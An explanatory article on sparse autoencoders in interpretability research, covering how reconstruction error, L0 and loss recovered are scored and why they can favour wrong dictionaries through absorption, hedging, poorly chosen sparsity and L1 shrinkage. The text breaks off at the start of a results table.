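# Evaluating sparse autoencoder features beyond reconstruction error

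## What sparse autoencoders are and how reconstruction is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. An activation is the vector of numbers that the larger network computes at one layer for one input position, which in a language model is a token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE approximates this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a trained network's internal variables produce its outputs. They hope that each direction stands for one thing the network represents, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, so that listing the directions in use would show what it represents about a given input.

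Researchers can easily measure how closely the sum matches the activation and how many directions the sum uses. Most comparisons between SAEs rely on these two measurements, but neither directly shows whether the directions are the right ones.

### Neurons, superposition and the dictionary

A network's neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation, are often poor units for describing it because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable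 Features in Language Models*, count them among the obstacles to understanding what networks do internally.

One proposed cause is superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property the network represents, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in small networks trained on synthetic data. In one demonstration, a network had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

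A high-dimensional space can represent many more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can have only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. This interference stays low when features are rarely active, because few are active at the same time.

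In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) represent three colour features in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red made of one third of full red is represented by the point (1/3, 0). So is a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, since 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the vertical parts cancel. The original colour therefore cannot be recovered from the point alone. If at most two of the three features may be active at once, (1/3, 0) can only be dark red, but salmon and white can no longer be represented because they need all three.

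Sparsity makes an overlapping code readable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when *n* feature directions in *d* dimensions are suitably spread out, a simple one-layer readout can identify which features are active. It works with high probability for random patterns with up to about *d*/log *n* active features. For certain highly symmetric sets of directions, it works for every pattern with up to about √*d* active features. These theorems assume the feature directions are known. Someone studying a real language model has only the activations and must infer the directions and their coefficients together, a problem called dictionary learning. An SAE is an approximate method for solving it.

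However, superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model's loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. They also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and some neurons still had no clean interpretation. This led them to decompose a network's activations after training instead of redesigning the network.

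### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write *x* for an activation of *n* numbers and *M* for the number of latents, the learned units of the SAE. *M* is usually much larger than *n*. The standard encoder computes how strongly each latent fires:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent either stays silent or fires with a positive strength. The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

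$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here *W*<sub>enc</sub> has *M* rows and *n* columns, *W*<sub>dec</sub> has *n* rows and *M* columns, and the two *b* terms are constant offsets. Each latent has a row of the encoder, which with its offset determines when the latent fires, and a column *d<sub>i</sub>* of the decoder, which is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. The decoder columns together form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

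Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers would prefer to penalise the *number* of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for ordinary gradient-based training. They penalise the sum instead, which also causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of how strongly latents fire.

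If decoder columns could have any length, training could drive the second term of this loss towards zero without making anything sparser. Suppose a latent fires at 4 and its decoder column has length 1. If the latent fires at 0.04 instead and the column is stretched to length 100, the reconstruction is the same and the latent still counts as active, but its penalty is a hundred times smaller. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, fix every column at unit length for this reason. Other designs prevent the problem by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its column.

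The encoder, a single layer with a ReLU, is deliberately weak. Exact recovery of sparse coefficients is computationally intractable in general, but stronger approximate methods exist. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over these methods partly because SAEs handle very large datasets well. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the network itself cannot recover from its own activations. An SAE's encoder closely resembles a layer of the network, so it should separate overlapping features about as well as the network does.

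### Measuring error and sparsity

The mean squared error (MSE) is the first term of the loss averaged over a dataset. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which varies greatly between layers, so researchers usually divide it by the error of a trivial guess: the mean activation x̄, offered every time. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, and subtracting it from one gives the explained variance:

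$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

A score of 0.9 means that the reconstructions miss a tenth of the variation in the activations. The formula weights every part of an activation equally, whether or not the network's predictions depend on it.

Sparsity has its own number, L0, the average count of latents that fire on one input:

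$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

An SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 50 describes each activation with about 50 directions and leaves the others unused on that input. Some latents, called dead latents, stop firing on any input, so the total number of latents can overstate how many directions an SAE offers. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. They cite an earlier autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and in their own tests up to 90% died when they took no precautions. They reduced the share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

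### Loss recovered

A reconstruction can preserve most of the variance and still lose something that the network needs. To test for this, researchers splice the SAE into the network: they run the language model on text, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, let the later layers carry on, and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. The measure is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Loss recovered places the result on a scale between two reference runs:

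$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{spliced}} - CE_{\text{normal}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{normal}}}$$

*CE*<sub>normal</sub> is the loss of the untouched model. *CE*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss under zero-ablation, which replaces every activation vector at that layer with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Suppose the model's normal loss is 3.0, zero-ablation raises it to 10.0, and splicing in the SAE raises it to 3.35. The SAE adds 0.35 to the loss, compared with 7.0 for zero-ablation, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.35/7.0, or 95%. But a rise of 0.35 is large for a language model, because it means the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct next token has dropped by about 30%. The score is still high because deleting a whole layer's activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction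 does well by comparison. If zero-ablation had raised the loss to 20 instead of 10, the same SAE would have scored 98%.

Gao and colleagues made this objection in 2024 and proposed measuring how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model that predicts only as well as the spliced one. This works because more pretraining compute yields a language model with lower loss. Their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss on the zero-ablation scale. The missing 1.8% was still enough to make GPT-4 with the autoencoder spliced in equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

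### The trade-off curve

Neither error nor L0 means much alone, since allowing more latents to fire generally lowers the error. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs at different sparsity settings and plot error or loss recovered against L0. One design beats another if it has lower error, or higher loss recovered, at every L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this comparison to argue for their Gated SAE. It needed about half as many active latents as the standard design for comparable fidelity, even though they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to offset the extra compute needed to train the gated ones.

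The curve is informative only in its middle range. As L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide dictionary that uses one latent per input. With a direction for every possible activation, it reconstructs perfectly at an L0 of 1, the best score the plot allows, and reveals no structure. Real dictionaries are far from that limit, but a larger dictionary still makes reconstruction easier, so it is risky to compare errors between dictionaries of different sizes.

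### The main variants

Much of the work since 2023 has gone into better ways of selecting which latents fire. The original design, ReLU with an L1 penalty, uses the equations above unchanged. A Gated SAE splits the encoder into two parts. The first determines which latents are active, and the second estimates how strongly they fire. The penalty applies to the first part. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, keeps values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest latents on each input, which fixes L0 in advance.

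Every input then gets the same number of latents, regardless of its complexity. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so *k* becomes the average number of latents per input. Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must a larger group containing them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This is meant to protect general latents from absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of what a general one represents and the general one stops firing in those cases. Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, each time choosing the direction that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracting its contribution.

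### What a recent release reports

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 language models. It covers every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and its SAEs use JumpReLU and Matryoshka training. The accompanying technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), reports L0, the fraction of variance unexplained, and the increase in the language model's loss after splicing. The loss increase needs no comparison with a zero-ablated run, so it avoids the inflated scale. It was higher for SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that carries information from layer to layer, than for SAEs on the outputs of individual sublayers. The unexplained variance was roughly the same in all these places, so SAEs with similar reconstruction scores can evidently differ in how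 much they damage the model's performance.

The paper also reports how often latents fire and an automated interpretability score. To compute the score, a language model writes an explanation of a latent from example texts, then uses it to identify which other texts make the latent fire. Suites such as SAEBench add further tests, including some against labelled concepts. Still, McDougall and colleagues state that there is no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its latents. Two years earlier, Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single metric to guide their work. They tried one based on total information, but it generally tracked neither sparsity nor their own sense of which latents were interpretable.

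Dictionaries are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. Even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues observe that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, though all three are functions of the input. Requiring that people understand a feature would exclude properties that a network has discovered and we have not. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but this definition is hard to apply to the network being studied. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are composed of features at all or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

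*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, separates three easily confused questions that bear on whether a dictionary's directions are the network's own features. The first is whether a sparse code reconstructs the activations, the second is whether its individual latents have coherent meanings, and the third is whether editing a latent changes the network's behaviour as its meaning predicts. Explained variance, L0 and loss recovered address the first question.

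## Why low reconstruction error does not single out the right features

Explained variance and loss recovered can both reach 100% for a dictionary whose directions are all wrong. Requiring sparsity rules out many of these dictionaries but not all, because a wrong dictionary can be sparser than the right one, or have a lower error at the same L0. This can happen even if, as SAEs assume, each activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature on the input, and the right dictionary is the list of those directions.

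### The coordinate axes as a dictionary

An SAE can reconstruct any activation exactly if it has two latents for each of the activation's *d* coordinates. One latent fires at ReLU(*x<sub>i</sub>*) and writes in the positive direction of the axis, and the other fires at ReLU(−*x<sub>i</sub>*) and writes in the negative direction. On the activation (3, −2), two of the four latents fire, at strengths 3 and 2, and the decoder returns 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0, −1) = (3, −2). For the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, 1,024 latents would be enough. Such a dictionary needs no training and only restates the values of the polysemantic neurons.

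Any other set of *d* perpendicular axes would reconstruct the activations equally well, so error alone cannot distinguish a set of axes from a rotated copy, though sparsity often can. Suppose a network has two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one fires at a time. If the latents lie along these axes, each activation needs only one latent. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, (1, 0) becomes 0.71·(0.71, 0.71) + 0.71·(0.71, −0.71), which needs two. The error is zero either way, but L0 rises from 1 to 2. Zhao's intuitive explanation for why sparsity penalties help is that most rotations of a sparse code make it less sparse. The coordinate-axis dictionary is far from sparse, since up to 512 of its latents fire on every input to that layer.

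### Absorption: a sparser dictionary that is wrong

Sparsity can also favour the wrong directions. For example, a parent feature might be "starts with S", with a child feature "is the word *short*" that fires only when the parent does. Suppose their directions, *p* and *c*, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it fires. The activation is then *p* when only the parent fires and *p* + *c* when both do.

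The right dictionary, {*p*, *c*}, needs two latents for *p* + *c*. The dictionary {*p*, (*p* + *c*)/√2} needs only one, with this encoder:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((p - c)\cdot x\big), \qquad f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,c\cdot x\big)$$

On *p* alone, the first latent fires at 1 and the second stays silent. On *p* + *c*, the −*c* in the first encoder cancels the *p*, so the first latent stays silent and the second fires at √2. Both reconstructions are exact. If the child is present in 30% of the parent's firings, the averages over those firings are:

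| | {*p*, *c*} | {*p*, (*p* + *c*)/√2} |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents (L0) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Sum of latent activations (L1) | 1.3 | 1.12 |

The second dictionary is at least as good on every score, yet its first latent looks like "starts with S" and fails to fire on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption* and proved that an SAE can reach it gradually. Their proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 to 1, with *p* − δ*c* as the parent's encoder direction and *c* + δ*p* as the child's decoder direction. Reconstruction is exact at every value of δ. When both features are present, the two latents fire at 1 − δ and 1, so the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ grows. The child's decoder column also grows longer, which can itself lower the penalty artificially. If we correct for this by multiplying each activation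 by the length of its column, the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues found that training does reach this solution. They generated activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of them. The first feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered every one. When the second could fire only together with the first, still on 5% of inputs, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and recovered the other two. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. There, firing one latent for the pair instead of two lets another latent fire and reduce error elsewhere.

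The activations alone cannot settle whether the absorbing dictionary is wrong, because a network with two mutually exclusive features along *p* and *p* + *c* would produce exactly the same activations. Varying the features' strengths gives some evidence, since one direction can then no longer fit every case where both fire. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, absorption became partial. The parent's latent fired at only 0.22 when both features were at 1, at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Checking which parts of an activation the network uses gives better evidence.

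### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues made this check in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, on the task of naming a word's first letter, where the correct answers are known. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activation, on the residual-stream activations at the new word. They used 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. For each letter they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The SAEs came from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

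No SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the chosen latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, they caught most words but also fired on wrong ones.

In one SAE from layer 3, with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on, is 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", a word that the S probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

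To see whether the model used that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's raw score for "S" fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. After they removed only the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting "starts with S" from the "short" latent, which is hard to explain if *p* + *c* is a single indivisible feature.

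They then counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs. A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, none of the main latents for its letter activate, and one other latent is clearly responsible. To qualify, that latent must point at least slightly along the probe direction, and its effect on the answer must exceed the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that are absorbed. Every SAE they tested had some absorption, including those they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates.

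The count is probably too low, since it misses words for which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by about layer 18 the model has moved the letter information to the position where it gives its answer. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples, although Chanin and colleagues report similar results over a range of values. Spelling is a narrow test, but its missing cases are easy to find, whereas nobody has a complete list of the inputs on which a latent that seems to represent deception should fire.

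### Rare features

An SAE can also leave a feature out entirely at almost no cost. If a feature fires on a fraction *r* of inputs with strength *s*, and no latent captures any of it, each firing adds *s*² to the squared error. Its average contribution is therefore about

$$r\,s^2$$

At strength 5, a feature that fires on one input in 10 contributes 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. One that fires on one input in 100,000 contributes 0.00001 × 25 = 0.00025. The rare feature would need a strength of 500 to matter as much as the common one. (The decoder's constant offset can add each missing feature's average strength to every reconstruction. This lowers the common feature's contribution from 2.5 to 2.25 and leaves the rare one's practically unchanged.)

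More data does not solve this. In 8 billion activations, the number Bricken and colleagues used, the rare feature would fire about 80,000 times, which is enough to learn from. But the number of latents is limited, and using one elsewhere usually reduces error more. Suppose a common feature fires on one input in 10 at strength 5, and is reconstructed with an error of length 0.1, or 2% of its strength. Removing that error lowers mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, four times as much as capturing the rare feature would.

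A sparsity penalty alone does not change this ordering, because a latent that fires less often also incurs a smaller penalty. This matters if researchers are looking for rare behaviour. Similarly, Zhao points out that a proposed explanation that accounts for a model's average behaviour can miss a pathway that operates only on unusual or adversarial prompts.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

When a dictionary has too few latents, parts of the features without their own latent can end up in the latents for other features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and traces it to the squared error.

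Suppose an SAE has a single latent, whose encoder and decoder share one direction, and must represent the parent *p* and child *c* from before. The activation is *p* on 30% of inputs, *p* + *c* on 10%, and zero on the rest. If the latent points exactly along *p*, it reconstructs *p* perfectly but misses all of *c* when the child fires, for an average squared error of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Tilting the latent to 0.96*p* + 0.29*c* raises the error on *p* alone from 0 to 0.08 but lowers the error on *p* + *c* from 1 to 0.45. The average falls to about 0.07, the lowest one latent can achieve, so the latent with the lowest reconstruction error is a mixture that matches neither feature.

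Chanin and colleagues found that a latent can mix features even without a strict parent-child relationship. In their experiments with two features and one latent, the latent mixed features that merely tended to fire together, although a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this when the correlation was weak. If one feature tended to be absent when the other was present, the latent learned one feature plus a negative component of the other, and a stronger penalty did not help. When the two features were independent, the latent correctly learned one of them.

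Absorption occurs when both features have latents, and hedging occurs when one of them has none. Shrinking the dictionary reduces absorption but worsens hedging, and widening it does the reverse.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to an already trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured hedging as the size of this shift minus the shift along random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero. When they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, the new latent learned to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent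 whose decoder lost the most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their smallest group of latents is in effect a narrow SAE, so it suffers from hedging. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight on the smaller groups' errors so that absorption and hedging partly cancelled. In a test with four features, the two cancelled almost completely. On Gemma-2-2B, a moderate reduction in the weight improved several benchmark scores, though Chanin and colleagues do not expect any single setting to remove both problems.

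### An L0 that is too low or too high

Even an SAE with a latent for every feature can learn the wrong features if too few latents are allowed to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* using 50 features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions and randomly correlated activations. An average of 11 features were active per input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on this data. With L0 set to 11, the true average, the SAE recovered the features. With L0 set to 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. With L0 set to 5, every latent was wrong to some degree.

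They then built an SAE from the 50 true directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5 as well. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. The trained SAEs had lower error than the correct dictionary at every tested L0 below 11. The trade-off curve would therefore have ranked the correct dictionary below the incorrect one.

A two-feature example shows how the wrong latents can give lower reconstruction error than the right ones. Suppose only one latent can fire on each input, and the activation is *f*<sub>1</sub> on 40% of inputs, *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> on another 40%, and zero on the rest. With latents along the true directions, the SAE fails to reconstruct *f*<sub>2</sub> whenever both features are present, for an average error of 0.4. If the first latent mixes the features in the ratio 6 to 4, the average error falls to 0.154.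 The absorbing dictionary, with latents along *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>, has zero error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for TopK SAEs whose encoder and decoder share their directions and have no offsets. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Suppose two features both have strength 1, and we tilt the first feature's latent by 0.01 towards the second feature. When that latent fires and the second feature is present but excluded, the squared error falls by about 0.02. On the latent's other firings, the error rises by at most 0.0002. The tilt therefore lowers the average error if exclusion occurs in more than about 1% of the latent's firings, and a smaller tilt lowers it at even lower rates. Gradient descent will therefore move away from the correct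 dictionary even if it starts there.

The theorem does not fully match the experiments. It predicts that two features will mix positively if they sometimes occur together and one is excluded. But in a five-feature experiment with a slightly low L0, uncorrelated features did not mix at all, and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. This is probably because trained SAEs have offsets, which can account for a feature's average level, so mixing reduces the error only when features are correlated. Negative mixing could affect many latents in a language model, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

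The effects of training at too low an L0 are also hard to undo. When L0 started at 20 and was lowered to the correct value of 11 during training, the SAE still learned the right features. When L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between decoder directions, since latents that contain pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions. In their synthetic data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of latents also predicted labelled concepts best at roughly that L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

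The figure of 200 is uncertain because some of the overlap curves are nearly flat over a wide range. In the first-letter experiment, the best single latents came from SAEs with much lower L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and the best L0 varied by letter. A single L0 may be too low for some latents and too high for others, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect from the pattern they saw at an L0 of 750.

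### When dictionary learning does recover the true directions

The SAEs above still recovered independent features, and correlated ones too when they had enough latents and the right L0. Mathematicians have also proved that, under certain conditions, the data determine everything about the dictionary except the order and scale of its directions. Such a dictionary is called identifiable.

Some of the classical theorems take the dictionary as known and ask whether an activation has only one sparse description. The answer depends on the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that a description with *k* active directions is the sparsest possible, and the only one that sparse, if

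$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

With μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active features. It is too weak for typical SAEs. Even in the best arrangement of 16,000 directions in 2,000 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine similarity above 0.02, so the theorem covers at most 25 active features, while many SAEs use 50 or more. But this limit is for the worst case, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues' result for random patterns suggests that most combinations of features remain distinguishable well beyond it.

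Learning the dictionary itself is harder. Among the results Chanin and Garriga-Alonso review, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave efficient algorithms that recover a dictionary exactly, and Wang, Wu and Yu (2020) proved that the true dictionary is the only sharp local minimum of an L1 objective. Both results concern dictionaries with only as many directions as dimensions, which excludes superposition. For larger dictionaries, Wu and Yu (2018) showed that the true dictionary can be a local minimum of an L1 objective when the number of active features is at most on the order of 1/μ². This limit allows far more active features than Donoho and Elad's, but the result applies only near the true dictionary and does not guarantee that training will reach it.

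More recent theorems address SAEs directly. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that features fire independently and that their directions never have positive overlap. They prove that as features become extremely rare, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error, and that they are the only solution to do so if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. This is because almost every nonzero activation then contains only one feature.

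When several features are active at once, an SAE with the true feature directions can still assign them the wrong strengths. In one of their examples, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with these directions reconstructs the activation perfectly by assigning strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is actually the strongest, then appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive.

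*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves an identifiability theorem that does not require knowing the number of features in advance. The theorem identifies the smallest set of features that meets its conditions, one of which limits how many features each data point can contain. However, choosing the smallest set would not by itself prevent absorption, because {*p*, *c*} and {*p*, (*p* + *c*)/√2} both contain two features.

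Language-model activations probably violate several of these assumptions. Their features are not independent, because every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S, and every dog is an animal. Dozens or hundreds of features may be active on one token, far from the limit in which Cui and colleagues prove recovery. Even very wide SAEs appear to miss features, so a dictionary is unlikely to have one latent for each feature. Some concepts may not have a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues that found concepts arranged in a circle, which no single direction can represent. In July 2026, Zhao still listed it as an open question which conditions make an SAE's dictionary identifiable.

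## How the L1 penalty shrinks activations and distorts the scores

Researchers add the L1 penalty to an SAE's loss to limit how many latents fire, but the penalty grows with how strongly they fire. Training can therefore lower the loss by making every activation slightly too small, even if the SAE has the right directions and could reconstruct its input exactly. This shrinkage raises the reconstruction error. The penalty also distorts L0 and can pull the directions away from the features.

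### Shrinkage for one feature

Suppose one feature is active with strength *g*, and the SAE has a latent that points exactly along it. If the latent fires at *a*, the squared error is (*a* − *g*)². Some implementations divide the squared error by the number of dimensions *d*, which gives the loss

$$\frac{(a-g)^2}{d} + c\,a$$

where *c* is the L1 coefficient. At *a* = *g* the error is zero, but the loss can still fall. Lowering *a* by a small amount ε saves *c*ε in penalty and adds only ε²/*d* in error, and the squared term is the smaller of the two when ε is small enough. The best value is where the derivative, 2(*a* − *g*)/*d* + *c*, equals zero:

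$$a = g - \frac{cd}{2}$$

The latent is too small by the same amount whatever the feature's strength. If *g* is smaller than *cd*/2, the formula gives a negative number, which the ReLU can't output, so the best value is zero.

With *c* = 0.002 and *d* = 512, the shortfall is 0.512. A feature of strength 5 appears as about 4.49, which is 10% too low. A feature of strength 1 appears as 0.49, about half its true value, and one of strength 0.5 disappears. The shortfall doesn't depend on how often the feature is active, because the fraction *p* of inputs on which it is active multiplies both terms and cancels. For the undivided loss with coefficient λ, the shortfall is λ/2.

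An ordinary encoder can produce exactly these values with an offset of −0.512, which makes the latent output ReLU(*g* − 0.512). Longer training therefore does not remove the shrinkage, because the shrunken values minimise the loss.

The same effect occurs in the lasso, a form of linear regression that Tibshirani introduced in 1996. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero and shrinks the rest. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) draws this parallel. One established remedy is to use the lasso to choose the predictors and then refit their coefficients without the penalty.

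### Two features at once

The shortfall changes when several latents fire together. Suppose two features are active, their unit directions have cosine similarity ρ, and their latents fall short by *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>. Under the undivided loss, the squared error is *e*<sub>1</sub>² + *e*<sub>2</sub>² + 2ρ*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>, and the penalty is λ(*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>) lower than it would be at full strength. Setting both derivatives to zero gives *e*<sub>1</sub> + ρ*e*<sub>2</sub> = λ/2 and *e*<sub>2</sub> + ρ*e*<sub>1</sub> = λ/2, so

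$$e_1 = e_2 = \frac{\lambda}{2(1+\rho)}$$

as long as both latents still fire. With λ = 1.024, which matches the example above, each latent falls short by 0.51 when the directions are perpendicular, by 0.34 when ρ is 0.5, and by 1.02 when ρ is −0.5. If the directions overlap positively, the two shortfalls point partly the same way, so the error grows faster and the optimum lies closer to the true strengths. If they overlap negatively, the shortfalls partly cancel.

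A feature of constant strength can therefore have a different activation on each input, depending on what else is active. Applying a fixed correction to each latent cannot completely undo this.

### Shrinkage in Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey (2024) looked for this effect in Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the output of each of its six layers, using an L1 coefficient of 0.002 and a squared error divided by *d*, as in the example. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations.

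To repair the SAEs, they inserted an adjustable multiplier for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then continued training parts of the SAE without the sparsity penalty. One version adjusted only the multipliers, another also adjusted the decoder's offset, and a third adjusted the decoder's directions as well. They had to keep the encoder fixed because training it without the penalty made L0 rise sharply.

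The table gives their results for the version that adjusted the whole decoder. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, measured here with the SAE spliced into the model, so lower is better.

| Layer | Length ratio, before → after | Squared error, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
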